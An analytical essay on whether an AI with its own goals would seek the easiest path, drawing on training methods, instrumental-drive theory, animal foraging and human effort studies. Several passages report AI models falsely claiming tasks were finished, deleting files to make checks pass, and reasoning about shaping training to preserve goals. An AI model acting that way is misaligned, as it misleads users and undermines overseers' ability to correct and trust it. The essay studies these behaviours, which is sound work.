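# Would an AI with its own goals take the easiest path, and would training make it do so?

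## What is the argument, and what could "the easiest path" mean?

The path of least resistance is the easiest of several ways to get something done. Biologists and psychologists have long used the idea to explain why animals and people avoid needless exertion. More recently, people have applied it to AI, particularly to agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Today's agents mostly work on tasks that people give them, but an AI system might one day have its own goals and keep them for months or years. One guess is that such a system would look for the easiest way to achieve them, as living things do.

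The guess rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Evolution shaped living things where food, time and safety were scarce, and it produced creatures that tend to save effort.
2. Developers also shape AI systems by optimisation, and they too work under constraint.
3. An AI system that comes out of such training may therefore carry a similar tendency.
4. If the system also had goals of its own, and some continuity from one task to the next, it would act on the tendency and take the easiest path open to it.

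Each of these steps has some plausibility, but "easiest" can mean several things, and a fact that supports the argument in one sense may be irrelevant in another. Suppose someone asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs computer programs, to clean up a project in which an automatic checker reports 400 errors. The agent could fix the errors one at a time, or find that most of them come from a single faulty definition and fix that. It could also clear the report by setting the checker to ignore the affected files or by deleting them. The easiest path could mean deleting the files, which takes the fewest edits, fixing the errors one at a time, which takes the least thought, or fixing the definition, which probably leaves the least work for whoever has to use the program afterwards.

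### How developers make a language model

Most of today's AI agents are built on language models. A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates one token at a time.

Developers start with pretraining, in which they run the network over a vast body of text and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, a training program measures the error and works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced it. The program then moves each weight a little in the better direction, in the simplest version by an amount proportional to how strongly the error responds to that weight, and repeats. This method is called gradient descent. If we picture the error as height on a landscape,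 the program measures only the slope at its current position and moves downhill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, pretraining covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

A pretrained model continues text. To make it useful, developers train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from human judgements or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Many recent models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which uses extra tokens but often gives better results. Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by adding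 software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes.

Training and using an AI involve several kinds of constraint. Developers have limited good data, chips and money. The network has a fixed size and can take in only so much text at once (its context length). An agent at work may have a deadline or a token budget. Such a limit pushes a model to economise only if using less improves its score, and often it does not. In ordinary pretraining, the network does about as much calculation on an easy word as on a hard one, and only accuracy affects its score. A length penalty, which lowers the score for every token written, does reward writing less. "Optimisation under constraint" describes both cases, so step 2 can be true without supporting step 3.

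### Goals, continuity and running water

A goal is an outcome that a system pursues across different situations, adapting its methods to each one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that every leading definition of agency includes goal-directed behaviour, but that there is deep disagreement about what goals are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats preference as the core of goal-directedness. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. By that standard, a model that only predicts human text has no goal, and it typically becomes goal-directed in the later stages of training.

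*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right, and it is a reason not to infer a goal from one striking episode. A rough test is still possible, which is to block the method a system usually uses and see whether it finds another way to get the same result. If a coding agent that cannot silence the checker deletes the files being checked instead, that suggests it is steering towards a clean report. It might instead start making real repairs. If it just keeps issuing the same forbidden command, talk of a goal explains very little.

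Water fails this test, so it is a poor model of an agent, although the phrase "path of least resistance" calls it to mind. Gravity and the ground determine how water moves at each point on a hillside. It doesn't compare alternatives, so it collects behind a low ridge even if there is a long drop on the far side. An agent can go uphill first, for example by spending an hour reading unfamiliar code to save ten hours of repairs. Water is a better model of gradient descent, which does follow the local slope. Anyone who reasons from running water to the conduct of an AI with goals has confused the process that made the system with the system itself.

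Continuity is the persistence of an agent's goals, memory and resources from one task to the next. Without it, an agent that finishes early has no later use for what it saved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that even having a goal requires some continuity, because something has to keep track of what the system values. Present systems have continuity only in part. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so the coding agent can carry what it learns about a project on Monday into Tuesday's session only through notes and files. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes most current systems as reactive, without stable goals across interactions, and says that agents' goals tend to drift over long stretches of work. Step 4 therefore applies mostly to systems that do not yet exist.

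### What counts as cost

Effort is what an agent puts into a task, and for language models researchers usually measure it in tokens, steps or time. Cost is broader and can include money, the risk of failure, and the value of whatever else the agent could have done with the same resources. *Laziness in AI*, a 2022 forum post, suggests two quantities a designer could have a system minimise, the energy used to carry out a plan or the computation used to make one. Minimising one can lead to the opposite plan from minimising the other. Patching 400 errors by rote takes less planning but more action than finding the faulty definition behind them.

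Experiments with real agents show the same trade-off. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared models at different settings for how much they reason before acting. Switching reasoning off did not eliminate the effort, because the agents then took more steps. The easiest path is therefore the option that takes the least effort among those that serve a given purpose, and the phrase has no meaning until someone specifies the kind of effort and the purpose.

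### Four claims under one phrase

People use "path of least resistance" for at least four different claims about AI:

- Easy learning: training settles on solutions that are easy to find.
- Cheap behaviour: the trained model spends little on its tasks.
- Cheap means: an agent with goals picks inexpensive ways of reaching them.
- Ease as an end: an agent wants ease for its own sake. ("Wants" implies no feelings here, only that ease is among the outcomes the agent steers towards.)

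Easy learning is a claim about which methods training finds easily. *Take 5*, a short forum post, explains that once a network has one way of solving a problem, a second way does not raise its score, so training does not push it to learn one. But a method that is easy to find can take many tokens to run. Suppose that the first method to earn good scores was to open every file and patch each error in turn. Training may keep that method, and the agent will then work through all 400 errors at great length, showing no tendency to save tokens or avoid effort. Trained models do not automatically save tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that agents at high effort settings used far more tokens on tasks that the same models also solved at low ones. A method that uses few tokens can also be hard to learn. Going straight to the faulty definition takes few tokens, but a model might need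 long training on many projects before it could do so.

Behaviour that takes little effort need not be an easy means to any goal. If an agent repairs 40 errors and announces that it has finished when the program still does not work, it has saved effort but has not found an easy way to produce a working program. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5. Given large, loosely specified tasks, the model regularly left parts undone and reported success, often when it was close to its context limit. The essay draws mainly on one researcher's own use of the model. It tentatively attributes the behaviour to a collection of habits from reinforcement learning, and probably not to a coherent goal. The habits may have come from a length penalty or from training runs that failed when they overran the limit.

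*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that illustrates the difference. It compares how well a model does on a task with an estimate of how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random choice. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly, but as often as they liked. Models from early 2025 that estimated a height well when that was the whole task often took too few measurements when it was one step in building a tower. Such models count as less goal-directed on this measure, so skimping on effort can be a sign that a goal only weakly influences behaviour. An agent with a firm goal, on the other hand, may do a huge amount of work. If the program will work only after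 400 separate repairs, making all of them is also the easiest way to get it working. A habit of choosing the easiest means is not necessarily easy to learn, since comparing how much effort different options take is itself a skill.

The remaining possibility is that the AI values ease as an end. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, helps to distinguish this from the other meanings. Its page on *Instrumental Convergence* observes that a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. Even an agent that cares nothing for rest therefore has a reason to prefer short plans, but it would switch to the long plan if that were safer. An agent that valued ease as an end would sacrifice some of its other goals to get it. It might still do a lot of work. *It's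 Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same supplement, imagines a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a harder-working servant. Similarly, the coding agent might spend a week writing a program to do all its future repairs. It might also misjudge the work involved and end up taking the longest route. Nor would a liking for ease necessarily be easy for training to find. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers who tried to instil such a trait would get only a surface patch.

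So none of the four claims implies another, although one may make another more likely. The same behaviour can fit all of them, as a case similar to the 400 errors shows. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave three Claude models 25 proposed code changes that contained planted violations of a project's rules, and ran each model five times on each change. Working alone, the largest model got rid of the violations in 100 of its 125 runs. In 44 of those 100 runs, it did so by removing what the change was meant to add, usually by deleting a new file. Perhaps earlier training had rewarded deletion and left a habit, or perhaps deletion was less work. It may even have been a sensible means to the model's goal, since the instructions were to fix any problems and keep the change minimal.

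Two further results suggest that the models weren't simply trying to avoid work. Wynter included five changes with nothing wrong in them, and the models working alone usually edited those too, although leaving them alone would have taken less effort. In another test, an outside checker told the largest model where each violation was and flagged any file that disappeared. The model removed nothing in 125 runs, but it did remove files in 17 runs when that flag was turned off. (Wynter's company sells the checker, though a separate program did the scoring.) A study by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), *AI Revealed Preferences*, is closer to the evidence needed to show that models seek ease as an end. They let 20 models choose tasks that the models then had to perform, and the models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious than when it was creative.

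### Which steps need evidence

Step 1 is a claim about biology that the study of animals can confirm or correct. Step 2 is true almost by definition while "constraint" stays vague, but defining the word precisely makes it a factual question about particular training methods and what they penalize in scoring. Step 3 is an argument from analogy rather than a logical consequence of the first two. Its strength depends on how closely gradient-based training resembles natural selection in whatever feature of selection produced thrift. The word "may" makes Step 3 hard to refute, but it also gives us very little information about how likely the tendency is.

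Step 4 could mean that an AI would choose means that save resources, or that it would seek ease as an end. The first claim is largely conceptual, because an agent with a goal, limited resources and other uses for them has a reason not to waste them, whatever its origins. On this reading, the argument doesn't need evolution or steps 1 to 3, but experiments would still have to show whether a particular system would see that reason and act on it. The second claim depends entirely on evidence, because having a goal doesn't imply a liking for rest. Both claims assume an AI with lasting goals of its own, and whether there will be one depends on what developers build and what their training produces.

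## Would an agent with lasting goals have reason to save effort?

An agent with a goal and limited resources has a reason to save effort, whatever process produced it, because anything it wastes on one part of the work is unavailable for another. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) extends this point to advanced AI, claiming that systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A drive in this sense doesn't imply an urge. A person who files a tax return every year has a drive to do so, even if they dislike doing it.

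The argument assumes nothing about training. Omohundro's 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), applies it to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter, and an agent wastes these when it loses them without gaining anything by its own standards. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, always moving to a city they liked better, and lose time and energy without gaining anything.

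An agent can use resources efficiently and still use a lot of them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would want a better search algorithm to get more from its computers, but it would also want more computers. The same essay describes a "resource balance principle", by which an agent moves resources between uses until a little more would do equal good in each. Under this principle, a coding agent that divides its time between reading code and testing repairs should move an hour from reading to testing if the hour would do more good there, but it could follow the principle perfectly and still work every hour available.

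### When is a resource worth saving?

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical version of the argument, which makes its conditions easier to see. In the model, the world consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks the plan that leads to the final state of the world it values most.

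Extra resources never hurt this agent, since it can leave them unused, and they help if its best plan includes an action it could not take without them. This gives the agent a good reason to acquire resources but a weaker reason to save them. Only the final state of the world counts in the model, so leftovers have no value. If the agent has 100 units of energy and its best plan needs 60, a version of the plan that wastes the other 40 is just as good. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which of several equally good plans the agent would choose. A real agent rarely knows exactly how much a plan will need, so it has some reason to keep a reserve, but only until the work is over.

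An agent has reason to save a resource only if the resource is scarce to that agent and has another use that serves its goals. Electricity is scarce to the company that pays for a data centre, but it is scarce to a model running there only if using more now leaves the model with less later, or if the model's goal includes keeping the company's bills down. People who describe AI as "resource-constrained" can easily overlook this, because the constraint often falls on someone other than the AI.

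The agent must also be able to take into account the effort its actions require. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues against Omohundro that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. This objection holds for an ordinary chess program, which compares moves on a board and cannot represent a power bill or a faster computer. It is weaker for a language-model agent that can read its remaining budget and write software. Such an agent can at least consider the options in Omohundro's argument, though whether it does so and acts on the result depends on the system.

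### Careful work or quick work

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, used this idea to explain why mental work feels unpleasant, in place of an older explanation that such work drains some physical resource. They proposed that the mental systems we use for planning and concentration can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them on one task means giving up the next-best use. In their account, the feeling of effort is how we experience the comparison between the two uses, and it pushes us to withdraw from the task. The next-best use need not be productive. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity during a simulated workday, gives the example of daydreaming, which a hard memory task prevents more completely than an easy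 one.

This account of human experience is disputed. *When do we experience effort?*, a 2026 paper, presents two objections to it as decisive. But the argument about AI only requires an agent to compare costs, which an artificial agent can do without feeling anything. A more relevant difference is that people can't copy themselves. If an operator starts a separate copy of an agent for every task, the time one copy spends does not delay the others. The copies may still compete for computing power, but the agent's time has little or no opportunity cost.

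A simple rule shows how opportunity cost affects the choice between options. Let *r* be what an option earns, *t* the time it takes, and *R* the average reward per hour that the agent could earn elsewhere. The agent should choose the option with the highest value of

*r* − *R* × *t*.

The term *R* × *t* is the reward the agent gives up by being busy for *t* hours. *Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006) uses this term in a model of how fast a rat should work for food.

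Suppose that a coding agent can repair a program carefully, which earns 10 and takes 5 hours, or quickly, which earns 7 and takes 2 hours. The units are whatever the agent's goal counts. The value of each option depends on *R*:

| Reward available elsewhere, per hour (*R*) | Careful work (10 − 5*R*) | Quick work (7 − 2*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
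| 3.5 | −7.5 | 0 |

Careful work takes 3 more hours and earns 3 more units, so the agent should spend the extra time only if it could earn less than 1 unit an hour elsewhere. If it could earn *R* = 2 units an hour elsewhere, careful work earns no more than 5 hours of that other work would. Quick work earns 3.5 units an hour and careful work earns only 2, so an agent with an endless supply of identical jobs should do them all quickly.

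An agent with nothing else to do has *R* = 0 and should work carefully. An agent whose goals outlast the task usually has other ways to use its time, which raises *R* and favours quick work. An agent that stops existing when the task ends has no such reason to finish early, unless someone else can use the time it saves to pursue the same goal.

Much depends on what counts towards *r*. Suppose that the quick repair leaves a fault that will later do 4 units of damage. If the agent's goal is a program that works, quick work really earns 3, and careful work is better as long as *R* is below about 2.3. If the goal is only to pass today's check, the fault costs the agent nothing and quick work still earns 7. The rule can thus recommend good work or shoddy work, depending on the goal. (If the goal were a high number in the agent's own score register, changing the number might be cheaper than either.)

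Saving time can also mean working harder. In the model of Niv and colleagues, a rat chooses what to do and how quickly to do it. Completing an action in time *t* uses *v*/*t* of energy on hurrying, where *v* reflects how demanding it is to hurry, so halving the time doubles that energy. The rat also forgoes *R* × *t* of reward, where *R* is its average reward per unit of time. If the food earned by an action doesn't otherwise depend on its speed, the sum *v*/*t* + *R* × *t* is lowest when *t* is the square root of *v*/*R*. If *R* becomes four times as large, the rat should take half as long and use twice as much energy on hurrying. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so its *R* is higher, and in the model it does everything faster, even grooming. Niv and colleagues point out that this is optimal, though it looks like a waste of energy. An AI agent with a lot of valuable work waiting might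 similarly use several computers at once to finish sooner. It would seem economical if we measured its effort in hours, but not if we measured it in electricity.

### Why a lasting agent might take the harder path

Continuity also gives an agent reason to do extra work now. Suppose the coding agent can write a tool in 6 hours that will save it 1 hour on each task, including the current one. Writing the tool loses 5 hours overall if this is the agent's only task, but saves 4 hours if it is the first of ten.

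Usually the agent won't know how many tasks are coming. Let *g* be the probability that each task is followed by another. The agent is certain to have the present task, has a second with probability *g*, a third with probability *g*², and so on. The expected number of tasks is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

The tool saves an hour per task, so on average it saves more than the 6 hours it takes to write only if the agent can expect more than 6 tasks, which means that *g* must exceed 5/6, or about 83%. At *g* = 0.5, the agent can expect two tasks and would lose 4 hours on average by writing the tool. At *g* = 0.9, it can expect ten and would gain 4 hours.

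The reward available elsewhere does not affect this result as long as an hour is worth the same now and later, because *R* multiplies both the hours spent and the hours saved. A deadline can make an hour worth more now than later. If an hour today is worth three times as much as an hour next week, the agent may be right to finish the present task by hand even though it expects many more. It could write the tool after the deadline, but the tool would then save time on fewer tasks. An agent that knows it has ten tasks gains 4 hours by writing the tool at the start and loses 1 hour by writing it after the fifth.

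In his efficiency argument, Omohundro notes that an agent spends resources once to discover and implement an improvement and then benefits for the rest of its life, so it should make improvements early. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use solar panels as an example of an action that recovers the resources it uses. The panels take a good deal of energy to make and only return it later, so an agent with no future would have no reason to make them.

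So a lasting agent may take what looks like the harder path. Someone who had asked for one repair and saw the agent spend 6 hours writing a tool might think it had been distracted. Counting only the present task, the tool is an expensive detour, but over ten tasks it is the cheaper option. This is a problem for the simple argument that a persistent AI would look for the easy way out. Persistence makes time more valuable, which favours quick work, and it also makes investments more worthwhile, which favours slow preparation. Which effect is stronger depends on the other work available and on how long the agent expects to continue. (The same calculation gives it a reason to make sure that it does continue. Omohundro treats that as a separate, self-protective drive.)

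### How to tell thrift from a liking for ease

All the reasons so far are reasons to save effort for the sake of something else. An agent that liked ease for its own sake would put a price on effort even when saving it served no other purpose. We can add this to the rule as a further cost, *c*, for each hour of work:

*r* − *R* × *t* − *c* × *t*.

Nobody can tell *R* from *c* by looking at a single choice. An agent that chooses quick work may have something better to do, or it may dislike working. To separate the two, an experimenter has to make *R* zero by giving the agent a generous budget that expires if unused, with no later task and nobody waiting for the result. If the agent still preferred 7 units for 2 hours' work to 10 units for 5, it would be giving up 3 units to avoid 3 hours of work, which implies that *c* is at least 1. An agent that saved effort only as a means to something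 else would choose the careful work.

Psychologists measure people's dislike of effort in much the same way. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much money participants would give up to avoid a more demanding mental task. If the harder task takes longer, that amount may partly reflect the extra time. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* describes two experiments that measured time and dislike of effort separately. The researchers recorded how much slower each participant was on the harder task, and used a test like Westbrook's to measure how much the participant disliked the effort. Most people strongly preferred the easy task. Some chose the harder one more often as the possible reward rose, and how much it slowed them down helped to predict this. An experiment on AI would also need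 to separate time from effort, for example by making an easy and a hard task equally long.

Even then, the agent might dislike something other than effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. The two ratings tended to rise and fall together, but only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task. If an AI avoided long tasks, we would likewise need to know whether it was avoiding the length or something that often comes with it, such as repetition.

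The test with free resources has other weaknesses. The agent might not believe that the budget is free. It might be content with any result above some threshold, in which case it could stop at 7 without caring about ease. Or it might have learned to stop early when resources were scarce and kept the habit. The experimenter could rule out a threshold by using a goal for which more is clearly better. A habit is harder to rule out, because it can look exactly like a preference for ease when the agent has only one way to save effort.

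A more demanding test would give the agent a chance to work for ease. Suppose it could work for an hour now to be excused from 3 hours of work later, with no effect on any other goal and no other use for the time. An agent that valued ease for its own sake would accept, but one that merely had a habit of stopping early, or saved effort only to serve other goals, would have no reason to. If the experimenter then removed that option and the agent found another way to avoid the work, this would be stronger evidence that it valued ease as an end. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and notes that such a goal would limit its growth and power. An agent that saved resources only as a means would use them for further work, so the two could behave alike at first and very differently later.

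### How far do present systems meet the conditions?

Within a single long task, current agents come fairly close to the situation Omohundro describes. They have a target to pursue, even if a person set it, and often a limited number of tokens. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training one such model by reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The training system generates attempts separately from updating the weights, so the model can make attempts on a very large scale without holding up the rest of training. The Chinese company Z.ai trained that model's successor, GLM-5.3, with a method that, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, splits long records of an agent's attempts into compacted segments. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports one test of long software tasks in which the model had a context window of a million tokens.

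Even a budget of a million tokens can be tight. If the coding agent had to deal with 400 errors one by one, it would have an average of 2,500 tokens for each. Using 50,000 on the first would leave fewer for the others, so the agent would have reason to save tokens. That reason weakens near the end of the session if the agent can't carry unused tokens over. If its goal is a working program, it should then use them to check its repairs, unless someone is paying for the tokens or waiting. If an agent stops with half its budget left and the program still broken, it is therefore hard to explain this as saving tokens for the sake of that goal.

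An agent keeps only its notes and files between sessions, but these can include a tool it wrote, which the next session can use. A person can therefore make building such a tool worthwhile just by giving the agent a lasting workspace and telling it that more tasks will follow. But the person also controls *g*, since they can delete the files or give the next task to a different model. Notes can describe a goal, but they don't ensure that the next session will give it the same weight, so a current agent may have a lasting memory without a lasting goal of its own.

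Training also connects an agent's present actions to its future, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely in later versions of the model. In October 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). Højmark and Newman found examples while reading records of standard tests. They had not tried to produce the behaviour, and the test environments did not mention training or future models. In some cases the model reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make it misbehave more often later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning.

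The finding is relevant to continuity because the model was considering effects beyond its current task. As with the decision to write a tool, the model may give something up now for the sake of later behaviour. If it turns down a shortcut because training might make a habit of it, thinking about the future has led it away from the easy path. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same ability to behave well during training, so that training would leave those goals alone, and then pursue them afterwards. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developers intended.

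This is still weak evidence of lasting goals. The model reasoned this way only occasionally, and a concern that appears in one transcript may be absent from the next. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking (choosing actions because the model believes its grader will score them highly) and elaborate thinking about how it was being tested. If so, it may have started as a way to get a good score. They recommend studying such reasoning during training, where they consider it most concerning, and not only in the finished model.

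In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes reasoning similar to GLM-5.3's by an unreleased model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. It also asked for outputs to be left out of training or for an attempt to receive a negative reward, which would be odd if it cared only about its current score. At other times it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

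## Why do animals save effort, and when do they not?

An animal that spends energy or time on one activity has less left for others, such as avoiding predators and feeding its young. If animals that waste less raise more offspring, and the offspring inherit the tendency, saving effort becomes more common over generations. The first step of the argument about AI relies on this process, natural selection. But natural selection favours saving effort only where energy or time limits how many offspring an animal can raise.

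For example, a starling with young may make 250 round trips a day between its nest and the place where it feeds. *Common Starlings (Sturnus vulgaris) increasingly select for grazed areas with increasing distance-to-nest* calculates that if that place is 200 metres away instead of 100, the parent has to fly 100 kilometres a day instead of 50. The extra flying uses about 47 kilojoules, roughly 30% of the energy one nestling needs in a day. Starlings that forage farther away also feed their nestlings less often.

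A parent could save even more energy by staying on the nest, but its young would starve. Selection favours a high net return, meaning the energy an activity brings in minus the energy it uses. The activity with the highest net return may be strenuous.

### Two principles of least effort

The best-known statement of the idea in psychology is the law of less work, which Clark Hull published in 1943. According to the law, if several ways of acting have brought an animal equal rewards equally often, it will "gradually learn to choose the less laborious behavior sequence" (quoted in Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010, *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*). Rats in a maze usually do this, avoiding the arm that takes more physical work. But the law applies only when the options are otherwise equal, so it doesn't predict whether a rat will take a little food at once or climb a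 barrier for a lot.

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf proposed a broader principle of least effort in 1949. He thought that people try to minimise the average amount of work they expect to do over time, counting future problems as well as the present one. Making a tool can therefore be the path of least effort if the tool saves more work than it takes to make. But Zipf's principle concerns only work, and an animal also has to decide how much work a meal is worth.

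### What starlings maximise

Biologists study that decision with optimal foraging theory, which predicts how animals will feed by assuming that they maximise a quantity called a currency. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) explain that most models use the net rate at which an animal gains energy over the long term, because this accounts for gains, losses and time. Biologists choose the currency in advance, by reasoning about what would help an animal survive and reproduce. This makes the theory easier to refute than if they inferred what an animal values from the same choices the theory is supposed to explain.

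Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, tested three currencies on starlings. If *G* is the energy gained, *E* the energy spent and *T* the time taken, the currencies are:

- gross rate, *G*/*T*
- net rate, (*G* − *E*)/*T*
- efficiency, *G*/*E*.

The birds could earn food by walking, which uses little energy but brings in food slowly, or by flying, which uses more energy but brings it in faster. The researchers set the amount of flying needed for one reward at 11 different levels. At each level, they adjusted the amount of walking needed until the bird had no preference between the two.

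The method works because each currency predicts a different point of indifference. Suppose that flying gains 24 units of energy an hour and uses 12, while walking uses 2:

| Currency | Value for flying | Hourly gain from walking that makes the two equal |
|---|---|---|
| Gross rate | 24 | 24 |
| Net rate | 12 | 14 |
| Efficiency | 2 | 4 |

A bird that maximised efficiency would come closest to the popular idea of an effort-saver. It would walk for as little as 4 units an hour, even though walking would leave it only 2 units better off each hour and flying would leave it 12 better off. The real starlings' choices fitted the net rate much better than either alternative. They took into account the energy that flying used, but they flew when that gave them a larger net gain.

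In the same experiment, the birds foraged for only part of the time available and rested for the remainder, which none of the currencies explains. Bautista and colleagues suggest that resting may be safer than foraging. Predators would then affect how long a bird forages but have little effect on whether it walks or flies. Another possibility is that the experiment made food unnaturally predictable, since each reward always took the same amount of work. Starlings may also just like resting, though the experiment gives no particular reason to think so.

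### Scarcity can make animals work harder

The argument about AI starts from scarcity, but scarcity can make animals work harder. In *Metabolic adjustments to increasing foraging costs*, captive starlings had to earn their food by flying between two perches 5 metres apart, and the researchers varied how often a flight produced a reward. When rewards were rare, the birds flew four times as much as when rewards were common, and used 43% more energy a day. Flying less would have left them hungry, but they saved energy in other ways, through lower body weight, smaller flight muscles and a slower resting metabolism.

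When food is scarce, goldcrests, which are tiny woodland birds, switch to foraging methods that use less energy. According to *Test of theory of foraging mode*, they hover to catch prey when it is plentiful and otherwise use slower methods. Hovering finds food quickly, but the extra food makes up for the extra energy only if there is enough prey. Yet the birds that used the slower methods in winter foraged all day without a break and into the dusk. In summer, adults without young to feed often rested, preened and sang.

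How hard an animal should work for food also depends on its body size and on how much food the extra work would bring. *To minimize foraging time, use high-efficiency, energy-expensive search and capture methods* compares hummingbirds, which usually hover at flowers, with Australian honeyeaters, which usually perch. Honeyeaters weigh about three times as much, so hovering takes far more energy for them, and they are no better at extracting nectar.

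### Do people avoid thinking?

Hull's law was about physical work, and psychologists long assumed it also applied to thinking. Kool and colleagues tested this in six experiments. In the first, 43 people chose a card from one of two decks 500 times. Each card showed a number, and depending on its colour, they judged either whether it was less than five or whether it was even. In one deck the task usually stayed the same from card to card, and in the other it changed 90% of the time. Switching takes concentration, so the second deck was harder, though nobody told the participants that the decks differed.

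On average, participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 84% of them chose it more often than the harder one. They had no reason to think it would let them leave sooner, because the researchers had said the session would last an hour. Fourteen participants made more errors with the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time, so avoiding mistakes doesn't fully explain the preference.

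The next four experiments gave averages between 61% and 73%. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar test on 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time. The average was about 0.8 standard deviations above chance, which psychologists usually call a large effect, though people still chose the harder option about a third of the time. People with higher IQs avoided that option slightly more, so the preference doesn't seem to come only from finding the harder task too difficult.

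In the last experiment, saving mental effort could make a game take longer. Participants had to fill or clear a board, a few pieces at a time. During most games the number of pieces suddenly changed, which sometimes made it quicker to switch between filling and clearing. Unpaid participants chose the slower course 43% of the time after such a change, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no strategy to abandon. For participants paid for each game they finished, the figures were 32% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Paying one cent a game had about the same effect as paying ten.

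These results come closer than the animal studies to showing a liking for ease itself, since the easier deck had no other obvious benefit. But it may have left more attention free for daydreaming, which would be another reason to choose it. The participants also had to do one of the two tasks, so their choices show that they preferred easy work to hard work, but not whether they would have preferred to do nothing.

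The preference also depends on how much harder one task is than the other and on what success is worth. In two experiments in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, where the options were fairly close in difficulty, participants as a group were roughly indifferent, and some preferred the harder option. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* found that people choosing a film made little effort when all the films were attractive, and more when finding a good one would make a bigger difference.

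### Working for food that is free

Some animals work for food when they don't have to. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen reported that rats would press a bar for food pellets even though the same pellets were freely available. Researchers call this contrafreeloading. Rats with more training earned a larger share of their food by pressing, so perhaps they were repeating a habit or had come to associate pressing with food. But Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997) report in their review *Free food or earned food?* that contrafreeloading also occurs without prior training. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists many species that do it, including pigs, giraffes, grizzly bears, chimpanzees and several kinds of parrot. It also lists starlings, so a bird that takes the effort of flying into account in one experiment may work for food it could get free in another.

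Inglis and colleagues think that the animals are gathering information. A food source that is worse today may be the best one next month, and an animal that has kept checking it will know. Any behaviour can be made to look economical by adding hidden benefits, but this explanation makes a prediction that could have failed. A hungry animal should care less about next month and take the free food. According to the same review, contrafreeloading does decline as animals get hungrier, and also as the earned food takes more work. When other researchers tried to repeat Jensen's result with hungry rats, only 3 of 25 preferred the bar.

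The information account also implies that contrafreeloading should be less common in species that don't depend on searching for unpredictable food. Species do differ. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) found that domestic cats prefer freely available food. Pet dogs are willing to work for food but have no preference for doing so, according to *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*.

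*Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes another theory, that animals find it rewarding to control their surroundings and so to succeed at a task. The two theories are compatible. The paper also notes that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals. Captive animals often have plenty to eat and little to do, so extra effort does them little harm. Contrafreeloading is therefore good evidence that animals don't have a general wish for ease, but weaker evidence that they would do unnecessary work where energy is scarce.

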